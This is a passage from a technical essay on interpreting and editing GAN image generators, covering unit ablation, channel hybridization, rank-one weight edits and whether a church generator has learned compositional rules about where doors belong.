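Ablating more units could help distinguish the two explanations. If chairs disappear once every unit that matches them is off, and the rest of the room stays intact, then the limit of 20 units explains why they remained. If chairs still appear, the later layers are probably redrawing them from the rest of the room, which is closer to what Bau and colleagues propose. Both explanations could be true, since training may devote more units to an object that appears in nearly every photograph. A fair test would therefore compare objects that are equally common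 but have different numbers of units.

In some scene types, ablation replaced windows with similar-looking objects such as paintings, which hints that the rest of the layer matters. The segmentation results show a successful removal because the window pixels are gone, but the wall still has a framed rectangle on it. The remaining units may have specified something of that shape, which later layers completed as a painting.

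A weak effect can also mean that ablation is the wrong test. In *Network Bending*, Broad, Fol Leymarie and Grierson (2021) grouped the channels of a StyleGAN2 church generator by where they were active in the picture. Switching off one group in layer 3 removed only a small piece of roof behind some trees. Multiplying the same group by 5 removed the trees and gave the church prominent gables on both sides. Broad and colleagues conclude that ablation alone can't reveal what a group does, because other channels can make up for its loss. This is only one picture, and a fivefold increase may push the activations far outside their usual range, so the second result may not show the group's normal role. The example is still a good reason not to dismiss a group as irrelevant just because ablating it changes little.

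The scene classifier in the 2020 paper has small groups of units that come close to being both necessary and sufficient for recognizing a type of scene. It told ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy. Without the 20 most important units of its last convolutional layer, accuracy fell to 53.5%, barely better than guessing. With only those 20 units left, it was 77.7%. The door units can't work like this because a classifier gives one answer about the whole picture, while a door needs a size, a material and an orientation, which come from the activations that the insertion doesn't change.

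A few image features may depend less on their surroundings. For the video artwork *Disembodied gaze*, Broad and colleagues switched off every group of channels in one layer of a StyleGAN2 face generator except the group for eyes. The eyes stayed intact amid a texture that looked like skin and hair. However, StyleGAN2 also feeds information about the face into later layers, so the eye channels did not produce the eyes on their own.

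### Exchanging channels between two pictures

Bau and colleagues insert an average value that may never have occurred in any picture. In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (2018), Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues instead take the values from a second picture and define when such an edit stays within what the generator can do.

Their paper uses "unit" in the causal-inference sense of one individual case, such as a patient in a trial. A "unit-level" effect is therefore the effect on one random input and the picture it produces. They use "channel" for what Bau and colleagues call a unit.

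Let $\mathcal{Y}$ be the set of all images that the unaltered generator can produce, and let $T$ be the change that an intervention makes to an image. The intervention is faithful if

$$T(\mathcal{Y}) \subseteq \mathcal{Y}$$

so that every edited picture is one the generator could have produced without the edit. A single exception is enough to make the intervention unfaithful. Besserve and colleagues mention two ways to leave the set: the result may be an artifact, or it may be a sensible picture of something the generator has never shown.

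They call a group of channels modular if it can vary independently of the rest of the layer. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of activation patterns that occur in normal generation, $\mathcal{V}_E$ the patterns of the group, and $\mathcal{V}_{\overline{E}}$ those of all the other channels. The group is modular if

$$\mathcal{V} = \mathcal{V}_E \times \mathcal{V}_{\overline{E}}$$

which means that every pattern of the group occurs with every pattern of the rest. Any exchange of values then gives a layer that could have occurred naturally, and the intervention is faithful.

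The door units are not modular if the generator never turns them on in the sky, because forcing them on there creates a combination that is not in $\mathcal{V}$.

Besserve and colleagues prove that a group of channels is modular if it shares no random inputs with the rest of its layer. The church generator can't meet this condition, because its first layer computes every location from all 512 random numbers. A group of its channels could still be modular, but this would have to be tested because the proof doesn't apply.

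In the exchange, which they call hybridization, the generator processes two random inputs, $z_1$ and $z_2$, up to some layer. The chosen channels' values from the second run then replace those in the first, and the remaining layers complete the picture. The exchange replaces each chosen channel's entire map, whereas a door insertion changes a single location.

To find suitable groups, Besserve and colleagues exchange one channel at a time and record which pixels change. The influence map of a group $E$ is

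$$\text{IM}(E) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1,z_2}\big|\,G_{E \leftarrow z_2}(z_1) - G(z_1)\,\big|$$

where $G(z_1)$ is the first picture and $G_{E \leftarrow z_2}(z_1)$ is the same picture with the group's values taken from the second run. A clustering algorithm then puts channels with similar maps together. This requires no segmenter, so it avoids errors in object labels, but it groups channels by where they act. Position is a good guide to facial features in closely cropped portraits. It is probably a poorer guide to church doors, which appear in different places and always overlap with a wall.

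### Faces, birds and a teddy bear

In a variational autoencoder, a generator that learns by compressing and reconstructing photographs, the method found three groups that corresponded to the background, face and hair in images of faces. In an ordinary GAN trained on the same collection, the groups were less intuitive, and one combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head.

In BEGAN, a higher-quality face generator, one group encoded the hair and the other two encoded different facial features. Exchanging the hair group gave the first face the second face's hair. Besserve and colleagues had to exchange matching groups in two successive layers to get a noticeable effect, even though the inserted values were natural.

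They measured the quality of these hybrids with the FID, scaled so that the distance between real photographs and ordinary BEGAN faces was 1.

| Hybrid faces | Distance from photographs | Distance from ordinary BEGAN faces |
|---|---|---|
| First group exchanged | 1.022 | 0.036 |
| Second group exchanged | 1.143 | 0.093 |
| Third group exchanged | 1.158 | 0.097 |

The hybrids were 2% to 16% further from photographs than ordinary BEGAN faces were. These distances compare whole collections of 10,000 images of each kind. They make it likely that most hybrids look normal, but they can't show that each one is a face BEGAN could have produced, which faithfulness requires.

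Besserve and colleagues also tried BigGAN, a large generator trained on ImageNet photographs, which are sorted into object classes. Exchanging channels between a rooster and an ostrich could change the background while leaving the bird almost the same. Exchanging them between a koala and a teddy bear produced one hybrid that showed the teddy bear in a tree and another that combined a teddy bear's texture with a koala's colour. The exchange therefore does not always separate an object from its setting.

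Success is hard to measure here, as it is for doors in unusual places. Besserve and colleagues gave three randomly chosen koala–teddy hybrids to four image classifiers. They describe the pictures as roughly a teddy bear in a koala's surroundings, yet 8 of the 12 answers were "koala". All four classifiers agreed on the first picture and split evenly on the other two. Either the classifiers relied on the background or the hybrids contained more koala than intended, and we can't tell which from the labels alone.

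The same exchange would be a useful test for doors. One could copy the complete maps of the 20 door units from one church into another, choosing some pairs where the door would land on a wall and others where it would land on sky. The door units would then have a natural pattern across the whole grid, so neither an artificial average nor too small an area could explain a failure to add a door. The combination of that pattern with the sky might still be unnatural.

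### Faithful output or new combinations

Besserve and colleagues want modules partly so that generators can show an object against a background where it has never appeared, which they compare to how people can imagine an elephant in a china shop. Requiring interventions to be faithful works against that goal, because if the unaltered generator can't produce a door in the sky, no faithful intervention can put one there.

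By this standard, if someone forces the door units on in the sky and the picture still shows an ordinary sky, that is a good outcome, because the generator could have produced the picture anyway. A door floating among the clouds would do what the editor asked but would probably be unfaithful. The teddy bear in a tree is less clear. The hybrid is faithful only if BigGAN sometimes produces such pictures without any exchange, and in that case it is not new to the generator.

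Door units would not resolve the conflict even if they were modular, meaning that they could take any value alongside any background. Active door units would then already occur in the sky during normal generation. If the generator drew some of those doors, an editor could add one to the sky, but only because the generator had never learned to avoid it. Otherwise, the generator's later layers would routinely discard the signal, and the editor could set the units freely and still get no door.

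The strict definition is too permissive because the random inputs follow a bell curve, which gives every region of possible inputs some probability. If one input in a billion yielded a door in the sky, an edit that produced the same picture would count as faithful. A more useful test in practice is whether an edited picture resembles what the generator *usually* produces.

### What an editor can rely on

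Insertion gives an editor control over the kind of object, but much less over its details. The generator fits the door to the façade, which saves the editor work but also prevents them from choosing a different fit. An editor who wants a tiny curtain door on a massive stone wall has no obvious way to get one with these 20 units. The surroundings also determine whether a door appears at all, so the editor has to look at the picture to know whether an insertion has worked.

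Removal works most reliably for things the scene can do without. Image defects are the best case, since a church or bedroom needs none of them, and people and curtains in conference rooms come close. Bau and colleagues removed most but not all of the pixels even in these cases, so some pictures may still contain people after the units for people are switched off. Objects that appear in almost every training photograph are likely to shrink or be replaced by lookalikes.

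Whether unrealistic pictures are a problem depends on the purpose. For someone retouching a realistic church, a generator that doesn't carry out implausible edits prevents mistakes. Broad and colleagues instead alter activations to get pictures unlike the training photographs, and artists have used their method to make portraits with impossible distortions.

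## Changing what goes where by editing the weights

Forcing the door units on changes the activations for one picture but not the generator's weights. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), Bau and colleagues instead changed the weights of a single layer, which alters every picture the generator makes afterward. They replaced domes with spires or trees in a StyleGAN2 church generator, and they reversed a link between windows and reflections in a Progressive GAN that generates kitchens. In his thesis, Bau describes activations as the data a network is processing and weights as the rules for processing it. If the weights prevent the generator from adding doors to the sky, editing them might allow it to.

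### A layer as an associative memory

Bau and colleagues treat each convolutional layer as an associative memory, a set of pairs in which a key retrieves a value. The key $k$ is the list of all unit activations at one location of the layer's input, which represents the context there, such as the top of a tower. The value $v$ is the pattern the layer produces in response, which determines what appears in the picture.

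With a 3×3 filter, each input location contributes to nine output locations. If a layer has 512 input units and 256 output units, a key has 512 numbers and a value has 256 × 9 = 2,304. The weights form a matrix $W$ with 2,304 rows and 512 columns, and

$$v \approx Wk$$

The arithmetic is the same as in an ordinary convolution, just grouped by input location. Overlapping values from neighbouring locations are still added together.

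This view is most useful in layers where the activations at one location produce roughly the same image patch with or without their neighbours. To find such layers, Bau and colleagues compared patches generated in isolation with patches of the same size from complete images. By this measure, the best layers for editing were 6 to 11 in StyleGAN2 and 4 onwards in the Progressive GAN.

### Rewriting one entry

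Let the columns of $K$ be the keys a layer has stored and the columns of $V$ their values. With more keys than dimensions, a matrix usually can't reproduce every value exactly. Bau and colleagues assume that training has found the weights $W_0$ with the smallest squared error, $\lVert V - WK\rVert^2$. At that minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$W_0KK^T = VK^T$$

Suppose an editor wants the key $k_*$ to retrieve a new value $v_*$. The least disruptive weights $W_1$ minimise the same error under the condition $W_1k_* = v_*$. The condition adds a term to the equation, with a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers:

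$$W_1KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Replacing $VK^T$ with $W_0KK^T$ and writing $C$ for $KK^T$ gives

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

The old values $V$ have dropped out. The direction of the edit, $d = C^{-1}k_*$, depends only on the chosen key and on how keys are distributed in general, and a sample of generated pictures is enough to estimate $C$. The added matrix has rank one, because each of its rows is a multiple of $d^T$. The condition $W_1k_* = v_*$ then determines $\Lambda$:

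$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_0k_*}{d^Tk_*}$$

For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda(d^Tk)$, so a key is safe from the edit if $d^Tk$ is zero.

Here is an invented example in two dimensions. A tower top has the key $(1, 0)$ and a treetop has the key $(1, 1)$. Values are pairs of numbers for "roof" and "leaves", so the tower top should retrieve $(1, 0)$ and the treetop $(0, 1)$. These weights do that:

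$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

To put leaves on towers, the tower key has to retrieve $(0, 1)$. The two keys give

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d = C^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Since $d^Tk_* = 1$, $\Lambda$ is $(0, 1) - (1, 0) = (-1, 1)$, and

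$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both keys now retrieve $(0, 1)$, so towers have leaves and trees are unchanged. If the edit had used the tower key itself as its direction, without $C^{-1}$, the treetop's value would have changed from $(0, 1)$ to $(-1, 2)$, because the two keys overlap.

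The protection is perfect here only because there are as many dimensions as keys. With a third stored key at $(0, 1)$, $d$ becomes $(2/3, -1/3)$, and the same edit changes the treetop's value by half as much as the tower's. A real layer has 512 dimensions but far more than 512 different contexts, so some side effects are likely.

A real layer also includes biases, normalisation and a ReLU, so the formula for $\Lambda$ no longer holds exactly. Bau and colleagues keep the direction and find the size of the change by gradient descent. An object that covers several locations may need several directions, making the edit higher rank. To make an edit, a user copies an object from one generated picture, pastes it into another, and marks a few similar places in other pictures to set the direction. One edit takes about eight seconds.

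### Domes into spires and trees

For the dome edits, Bau and colleagues changed layer 7 of the StyleGAN2 church generator and tested the result on 10,000 images. They used the segmenter to count how many dome pixels had changed to the new class. To measure side effects, they compared the rest of each picture before and after the edit using LPIPS, a perceptual distance that is 0 for identical pictures. Crowd workers also chose the more realistic picture from pairs of edited ones.

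| What changed | Spire: dome pixels changed | Spire: side effects | Spire: judged more realistic than the restricted edit | Tree: dome pixels changed | Tree: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, restricted directions | 92.03% | 0.02 | – | 48.65% | 0.03 |
| Same, but optimising $\Lambda$ directly | 80.03% | 0.10 | 53.7% | 59.43% | 0.13 |
| One layer, any direction | 80.69% | 0.29 | 38.1% | 41.32% | 0.45 |
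| All weights (fine-tuning) | 41.16% | 0.36 | 27.1% | 10.16% | 0.31 |
| Nothing (original picture) | – | – | 63.8% | – | – |

Fine-tuning could adjust far more weights, yet it changed fewer than half as many dome pixels and disturbed the rest of the picture much more. Bau and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since so many adjustable weights let the generator match the few examples without learning a change that carries over to other churches.

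The realism scores are hard to interpret because a picture can look realistic if the edit left it unchanged. Workers preferred the original to the restricted edit in 63.8% of comparisons. They preferred the fine-tuned pictures in only 27.1%, even though these had kept most of their domes, so fine-tuning must have damaged them in other ways. Bau and colleagues didn't test the realism of the tree edit because trees on towers are meant to look unrealistic.

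The 92.03% figure measures how many dome pixels the segmenter labelled "building" after the edit, not how many domes became good spires. A dome that turned into a flat roof would have counted too.

The reason trees were less successful than spires is also unclear. The spire edit had rank ten and the tree edit rank one, so the two differed in more than their target. Leaves may be harder to attach to a tower, one direction may not be enough, or the segmenter may label a tree as a building when the tree stands on one. Bau and colleagues also pulled the random inputs halfway towards their average, which makes generated churches more typical, so the edits might work less well on unusual churches.

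### Windows and reflections

Unlike the dome edit, which replaces an object in place, the kitchen experiment concerns two objects in different places. In the Progressive GAN for kitchens, forcing window units on adds windows to a wall and also adds reflections to shiny tabletops. Removing the windows dims the reflections.

Bau and colleagues trace this observation to *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior* (Bau, Strobelt and colleagues, 2020), first presented in 2019. That paper extends GANPaint from generated pictures to real photographs. The method finds layer-4 activations that roughly reproduce a photograph, applies the user's brush strokes, and adjusts the later layers until the untouched areas match the original.

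The text of the 2019 paper doesn't discuss reflected light, though it warns that adding or removing one object may affect others. Bau (2020) labels a window, its reflections and some distortions as "non-local editing effects" of the earlier method in the workshop slides *Rewriting Generative Networks*. The original evidence therefore seems to be example pictures rather than a measurement.

To reverse the link, Bau and colleagues generated each of 15 kitchens twice, once with the window units on and once with them off. A person marked areas away from the windows where the reflected light differed. The researchers then adjusted the weights so that these areas became dark when there was a window and bright when there was none, reducing the change to rank one every ten steps. They tried this on each layer and chose the edit to layer 6 because it fitted the targets best. After this edit, adding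 windows weakens the reflections and removing windows strengthens them.

A single direction can reverse a relationship because the edit has to separate only two cases. Suppose a tabletop's brightness is 1 with a window and 0 without, and that some combination of the layer's inputs is +1 with a window and −1 without. Subtracting that combination from the brightness gives 0 with a window and 1 without.

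However, this direction came from fitting the 15 pairs, not from the formula $C^{-1}k_*$. The experiment shows that a rank-one change can reverse the link, but it doesn't test whether the formula would have found that change. Bau and colleagues also don't report a success rate on new kitchens or any measure of side effects.

The link probably also has a limited range. If the window units are in layer 4, as in GANPaint, the 62-pixel limit applies, and the window can't affect a reflection more than about a quarter of the picture's width away. The generator imitates one visible effect of light over short distances but doesn't simulate how light crosses a room.

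An edit may also be unable to separate objects that usually change together. *Turning off lights with model editing*, a forum post about related lighting edits in a GAN, describes pictures with two lamps whose brightness changed together. The researchers found no unit that controlled only one lamp.

### Removing watermarks

Some of the photographs used to train the StyleGAN2 church generator have watermarks, and the generator sometimes produces similar text in the middle or at the bottom of an image. Bau and colleagues used this flaw to compare switching off units with editing weights. They marked the text in ten generated images, found the 60 units that matched it best, and switched off either the top 30 or all 60. Then they counted the remaining watermarks in 1,000 images.

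| Change to the generator | Marks in the middle | Marks at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one weight edit | 0 | 0 |

Switching off all 60 units also began to distort the churches, while the weight edit changed little besides the text. The difference between 4 marks and 0 is small and might not appear in another 1,000 images, so the stronger argument for the weight edit is that it did less damage.

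The weight edit depended on the other method because it needed a clean picture as its target. Bau and colleagues took that picture from a case where switching off 30 units had worked. The edit then removed marks that switching off the units had left behind.

Switching off units is also a weight edit. Setting a unit to zero in every picture has the same effect as setting its column of the next layer's weight matrix $W$ to zero, so switching off 30 units is an edit of rank up to 30. Each direction in that edit involves a single unit, whereas the rank-one edit can combine all the units in one direction. The success of the rank-one edit suggests that the generator represents watermarks by a pattern across many units, which a set of individual units can only approximate.

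### Where the regularity is stored

On their project page, Bau and colleagues present the associative memory as a hypothesis and suggest that each rule corresponds to one line of memory that an editor can rewrite freely. The edits support part of this, because a small change to one layer can change what the generator draws in a whole class of contexts, including in pictures not used to make the edit.

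This doesn't show that the regularity was stored in that layer alone. In a chain of two layers, each with a single weight, the output is $y = w_2w_1x$. If both weights are 1, changing either one to −1 reverses the relationship between $x$ and $y$. The relationship depends on both layers, but someone who edited only the second might conclude that it was stored there. The reflection edit leaves the same uncertainty. Layer 6 gave the best fit, but without the results for the other layers we can't tell by how much.

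The dome edits are better evidence about the direction of the change than about its location. When Bau and colleagues removed the restriction on direction but stayed in the same layer, side effects for spires rose from 0.02 to 0.29, and the edit changed fewer dome pixels. The restriction clearly helps, but any tight restriction might reduce side effects. A useful control would be an edit of the same rank that uses the keys themselves, without $C^{-1}$. If the formula is right, that edit should cause more unintended changes elsewhere in the picture.

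The approach also works outside image generators. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) edited an image classifier so that it treated snowy roads like ordinary roads. They used one altered picture of a police van, and the classifier then made fewer mistakes on other kinds of vehicle in snow. Fine-tuning on the same picture didn't help. The edit lowered accuracy on 246 other test pictures containing snow only from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three pictures. This isn't an independent replication, because Bau is a co-author, but the result makes it less likely that the dome results depend on a peculiarity of StyleGAN2.

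### No published door in the sky

On his thesis website, Bau says the chapter on weight editing is about rewriting contextual rules like the one that keeps doors out of the sky. The edits in the paper and on its project page put trees on towers, hats on horses and people in front of churches, but none of them puts a door in the sky.

In a workshop slide titled "Doors in the sky? A difficult case", Bau proposes a patch of sky above a rooftop as the context and a door as the goal, but the slide's text gives no result.

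The sky is harder to edit than a tower, plausibly because neighbouring locations in a clear sky look much the same. If their keys are the same too, they have to retrieve the same value, so the layer can't draw the top of a door at one location and the threshold at another. A dome looks different at its tip, edges and base, so its locations have different keys, and each can retrieve a different part of a tree. The rooftop in Bau's example may make the sky easier to edit by making the part next to it distinguishable from the rest.

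Even if such an edit worked, it would change what the model draws for "sky above a rooftop" and add doors to churches where nobody had forced the door units on. This would show that a layer can learn to draw doors in a new place, but it wouldn't explain why forcing the door units on doesn't add doors there.

A closer test would edit the value for a sky location whose door units are already on. The aim would be to make the usual insertion work in the sky while leaving ordinary pictures alone. Simple arithmetic shows why this is difficult. Suppose a door location differs from a bare wall only in its door units, and that these units are equally inactive in walls and sky. Then

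$$k_{\text{sky with door units}} = k_{\text{sky}} + k_{\text{door}} - k_{\text{wall}}$$

A change to $W$ acts on each key linearly. If it leaves the values for ordinary sky, doors and walls unchanged, it also leaves the value for the fourth key unchanged, and the door still doesn't appear. An edit that makes the door appear therefore has to alter at least one of those three ordinary values.

The same arithmetic shows that $W$ alone can't explain the original result. When the same change in the door units reaches the linear step, it adds the same amount to a wall as to the sky. The different results must come from other steps, such as normalisation and the ReLU, whether they suppress the door signal or merely fail to support it.

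The least harmful edit might strengthen the response to door units everywhere. Ordinary doors would become bolder, and a door inserted in the sky might be strong enough to appear. Researchers could repeat the door test before and after such an edit, count the results separately for each background, and measure side effects on unaltered churches. This would show how much the generator has to change before it draws a door in the sky.

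## Whether the generator has learned a compositional rule

If the church generator follows a rule about where doors belong, forcing the door units on in the sky should add no door. The same would happen if the generator merely reproduced what its training photographs contain, and the door experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations. The evidence is better for the weaker claim that the generator represents objects separately and combines them.

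### Co-occurrence, composition and rules

A generator reproduces co-occurrence if it draws objects together about as often as they appear together in the training photographs, and in the same places. It could do this by storing whole scenes, without representing a door as a separate object.

To have learned a compositional rule, the generator must represent objects separately and have a general way of combining them in one picture, so that it can put a door on a building where no training photograph showed one.

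A compositional rule, such as "doors go in walls," governs which kinds of object may stand in which relation, in new arrangements as well as familiar ones. People seem to grasp relations in this general form. *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup*, a paper on human vision, points out that we can see one thing as in or on another even in unfamiliar cases.

Suppose a training set of photographs shows wooden doors in both stone and brick walls, but iron doors only in stone walls. Three hypothetical generators trained on it would differ as follows.

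| Arrangement (invented data) | In the photographs | Copies co-occurrence | Composes without a rule | Follows "doors go in walls" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden door in a brick wall | Yes | Draws it | Draws it | Draws it |
| Iron door in a brick wall | No | Doesn't draw it | Draws it | Draws it |
| Wooden door in the sky | No | Doesn't draw it | Draws it | Doesn't draw it |

A generator would leave doors out of the sky whether it was copying its training photographs or following a compositional rule. Distinguishing the two requires testing an arrangement that the rule allows but the photographs don't contain, such as an iron door in a brick wall.

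Public descriptions of the church generator differ in how much they claim. On their project page, Bau and colleagues contrast composing a scene from known objects with memorising and replaying an image. They write that their evidence shows the networks have learned "some aspects of composition", which falls short of claiming that the networks have learned a rule. Their 2020 statement about a structure that prevents misplaced doors comes closer to that claim.

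In July 2019, MIT News' *Teaching artificial intelligence to create visuals with more common sense* went further, reporting that GANpaint Studio, the version of the painting program that edits real photographs, seemed to have learned "simple rules about the relationships between objects". Its example was a window in the sky, although the published measurements are for doors. The article also quoted Jaakko Lehtinen of Aalto University as saying that GANs learn something "beginning to look a bit like common sense". Lehtinen did not work on the project, but he co-authored the paper that introduced Progressive GAN. His remark is a cautious impression of the results and adds no evidence.

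### Which relations a door in the sky violates

An object can "belong" in a scene in several senses. *Scene Perception* (Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz, 1982) lists five relations between an object and its setting, and proposes that a scene looks normal if its objects violate none of them. The table applies this list to a door in the sky and a door standing on a lawn.

| Relation | What it requires | Door in the sky | Door on a lawn |
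|---|---|---|---|
| Support | The object rests on a surface | Violated | Satisfied |
| Position | The object is in a usual place for that scene | Violated | Violated |
| Probability | The object is likely in that kind of scene | Satisfied, since churches have doors | Satisfied |
| Size | The object has a familiar size relative to others | Depends on the door | Depends on the door |
| Interposition | The background doesn't show through the object | Violated only if clouds show through | Violated only if grass shows through |

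Doors also fail to appear on grass, which could support them, so a lack of physical support can't be the whole explanation. Position fits all the failures better, because the sky, trees and grass are unusual places for a door.

Biederman and colleagues define the relation Position by where an object is often found. A generator that reproduces those frequencies would respect Position automatically, so identifying it as the violated relation doesn't show that the generator follows a rule.

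Support could be a better test because it applies to many kinds of object. Biederman and colleagues note that floating is normal for some objects, such as birds and balloons. A general rule about support would have to allow birds in the open sky but not doors, windows or domes. If one mechanism blocks all three, a weight edit that lets doors appear in the sky should make windows and domes easier to add there too. If the generator has learned a separate pattern for each object, the edit should make only doors easier to add.

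People could judge the results of such a test if they had enough time. Biederman and colleagues showed each scene for 150 milliseconds, and viewers were slower and less accurate at detecting objects that violated any of the relations except Interposition. Raters who only glance at a picture might therefore miss a floating door, as a segmenter might.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for a rule rests on four premises:

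1. The same forced units give different results in different places.
2. The difference follows kinds of object, such as wall and sky.
3. The difference isn't an artefact.
4. It also holds for arrangements that were absent from training.

The experiments of 2018 and 2020 both support the claim that identical insertions have different results in different contexts. By itself, this is little evidence that the generator has learned a compositional rule, because almost any neural network responds differently in different contexts. Even a single unit that needs two inputs at once responds to one only when the other is present, without having learned a rule about objects.

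The evidence is good that the results differ between object classes, since the averages for buildings are far above those for trees and sky. But walls also differ from sky in having straight edges, stone or brick textures and dark openings. A generator that added doors wherever it found stone texture next to a vertical edge would produce much the same averages. The background's class also doesn't determine whether a door appears in a particular place, since some places on a building gain none.

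Rock would help separate the effect of texture from that of object class, because it can look like a stone wall without being part of a building. There should be plenty to test, since Bau and colleagues report on the project page for *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* that a Progressive GAN for churches draws more rock, earth and rivers than its training photographs contain. Texture would be the better explanation if doors appeared on bare rock when the door units were forced on. If none appeared, texture alone would not be enough to explain where the generator adds doors.

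Whether the contrast is an artefact remains open, mainly because inserting a door in the sky may create activations that never occur naturally.

The premise about new arrangements has the least support. Doors in the sky were presumably absent from the photographs, but a generator that only copies co-occurrence would omit them too. The successful insertions are new only in that each generated church with its added door probably differs from any single photograph. This is evidence that the generator isn't replaying stored images. But a façade is the most familiar place for a door, so these successes support composition but provide little evidence about whether the generator has learned a rule.

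### Rare is not the same as impossible

Doors in walls are both common and sensible, and doors in the sky are neither, so the experiment can't show whether the generator responds to how often an arrangement occurs or to whether it makes sense.

Research on human vision has a similar problem. Greene (2013) points out in *Statistics of high-level scene context* that experimenters usually choose "consistent" objects by intuition, which captures what is plausible rather than what is probable. Her example is a study that used a sand castle as the consistent object for a beach, even though most beaches don't have one.

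For church photographs, the two properties give four cases.

| | Physically sensible | Not physically sensible |
|---|---|---|
| **Common in photographs** | Door in a wall | Watermark text across a church |
| **Rare or absent** | Door in a treehouse | Door in the sky |

The door experiment compares the upper-left case with the lower-right one. The other two cases are more informative because they cover placements that are sensible but rare, or common but not sensible.

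Watermarks suggest that frequency matters more, since the StyleGAN2 church generator reproduces them even though real churches have no text hanging in front of them. Similarly, in a Progressive GAN living-room generator, Bau and colleagues found a layer-4 unit that is active on white bars at the top and bottom of the picture, which come from the image format rather than from living rooms. A generator can thus learn regularities of photographs that don't hold in the world. It may still have learned a rule about doors, but frequency is enough to explain why doors don't appear in the sky.

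A treehouse would distinguish between two rules the generator might have learned. If it has learned "no doors near trees", it should leave the treehouse without a door. If it has learned "doors go in walls", it should allow a door in the treehouse's wall but not in a bare trunk. The absence of doors on ordinary trees fits both rules because those trees have no walls, so it doesn't show how the generator would treat a treehouse.

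An experimenter could try to build the missing wall with the existing generator by forcing on GANPaint's 20 brick units among the branches and then adding the door units. The control would be to force on the brick units alone. If bricks appear and a door then forms in them, the generator is responding to the wall even in an unusual place. The same test in the sky would separate two of Biederman's relations, since a door in floating bricks would be in a wall but would lack support. If no bricks appear, the test provides no evidence about doors.

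### What walls behind trees add

The strongest evidence that the generator has learned a compositional rule is that walls and windows appear when the tree units are turned off. Bau and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the generator has a "structured statistical model" of the scene that goes beyond the patterns of visible pixels.

If this interpretation is right, the generator represents a wall and a tree at the same place and draws the tree in front. This is a clear case of composition. It also satisfies interposition, the rule that an opaque object hides what is behind it, because the wall doesn't show through the tree. A generator that stored only finished pictures would not need to compute a window hidden behind the tree.

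Even if the later layers only continue the neighbouring walls into the gap, that is more flexible than replaying a photograph. To tell the two explanations apart, one could take a tree in front of a church, replace the values of all units except the tree units at its locations with values from a tree in an open field, and then switch the tree units off. If the window that appeared before is gone, the information about it was at those locations. If it still appears, the neighbours were enough to produce it.

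The pictures are stronger evidence of composition than of a learned rule. The training photographs already include churches without trees in front, so removing the trees to reveal an ordinary façade doesn't test whether the generator can apply a regularity to a new kind of arrangement.

The generator also does not fully separate objects from one another, as the kitchen reflections and the koala–teddy hybrids show. It is therefore fair to say that it has learned only "some aspects of composition".

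### Objects the generator leaves out

An object can also be missing because the generator can't draw it. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) studied such omissions in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, using generators of churches and bedrooms, among others. They ran a segmenter on 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 photographs, and compared how many pixels each object class covered in the two sets.

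To summarise the differences in one number, they defined the Fréchet segmentation distance (FSD):

$$\text{FSD} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mu_g$ and $\mu_t$ are the mean pixel counts of each class in generated pictures and training photographs, and $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_t$ describe how the counts vary together. The distance was 85.2 for a Progressive GAN trained on bedrooms but only 5.57 between two random samples of real bedroom photographs, so sampling error can't explain most of the gap.

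The church generator drew too few people, cars and fences. Bau and colleagues then searched for the generator's closest reconstructions of individual real photographs. Large human figures were missing from these reconstructions rather than distorted. MIT News' *Visualizing an AI model's blind spots* describes a photograph of newlyweds kissing on church steps. In the reconstruction, the couple had vanished, leaving a texture like a wedding dress on the cathedral door.

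The church generator neglects people, even though the photographs show people in front of churches. A missing object is therefore not in itself a sign that the generator has learned where the object belongs. Frequency doesn't fully explain the omissions. Bau and colleagues ask why the generator omits people when they are more frequent in the photographs than other classes, such as fountains.

Unlike people, doors are objects the generator can draw, at least on buildings. It might still be unable to draw a door surrounded only by sky. Copying a block of activations from another church doesn't settle this, because the block may include activations for part of the wall.

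The reconstruction method could test for this inability. It splits the generator $G$ into early layers and later layers $G_f$, and searches for activations between them that make $G_f$ reproduce a given picture. Every picture that $G$ can make is also one that $G_f$ can make:

$$\text{range}(G) \subseteq \text{range}(G_f)$$

If no activations make $G_f$ draw an object, then $G$ can't draw it either. But $G$ may be unable to draw an object that $G_f$ can draw, because the early layers may never produce the activations that the search finds.

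For the door test, one would split the generator after layer 4, paste a door into the sky of a generated church, and search for the closest reconstruction of the edited image. If a clear door appears, the later layers can draw a door in the sky, but activating the door units is not enough to produce one. If the best reconstruction has no door, the later layers may be unable to draw one there, which would explain the failed insertion without a rule. The same test would also need to be run with a door pasted onto a wall.

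The search could also miss a door in the sky that $G_f$ can draw. Bau and colleagues start from an estimate of the random input, allow small changes at each early layer and penalise their size, to stay close to activations that the early layers normally produce. The penalty might therefore rule out a door in the sky because its activations are unusual. The test should repeat the search with a much weaker penalty.

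The same method shows how strongly a generator can make unfamiliar scenes resemble familiar ones. When Bau and colleagues used the bedroom generator to reconstruct a photograph of a dining room, a table with a white tablecloth came out looking like a bed with a white sheet. A similar effect might erase a door inserted in the sky.

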